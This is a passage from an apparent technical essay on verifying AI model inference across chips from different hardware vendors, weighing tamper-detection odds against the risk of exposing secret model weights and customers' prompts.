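Giving each checker only part of the model also limits the exposure. Suppose B repeats the first half of the layers and C the second half, each starting from internal values that chip A recorded. To get the whole model, an attacker must then compromise either A or both B and C, which has a probability of about 1.01%, barely more than the 1% for A alone. This makes the check weaker, because an attacker who controls A and either checker can tamper with the half that this checker covers. The chance of that is 0.01 × 0.0199, or about one in 5,000, compared with one in a million when both checkers repeat everything. Half a model may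 also be valuable to a thief, and recording the internal values takes storage.

The operator can use a third vendor more sparingly for the same reason. If the operator uses C's chips only to settle disagreements between A and B, they need the weights only during an investigation, and the operator can remove the storage and cut the power afterwards.

How much the exposure to another vendor matters depends on what the operator has to protect. A company that runs an openly published model has no weights to hide, though its customers' prompts may still be private. A developer that already serves its secret model on three vendors' chips adds little exposure by checking one against another. The exposure matters most for a developer that keeps a secret model on one vendor's hardware and would have to copy it to another's to run the check.
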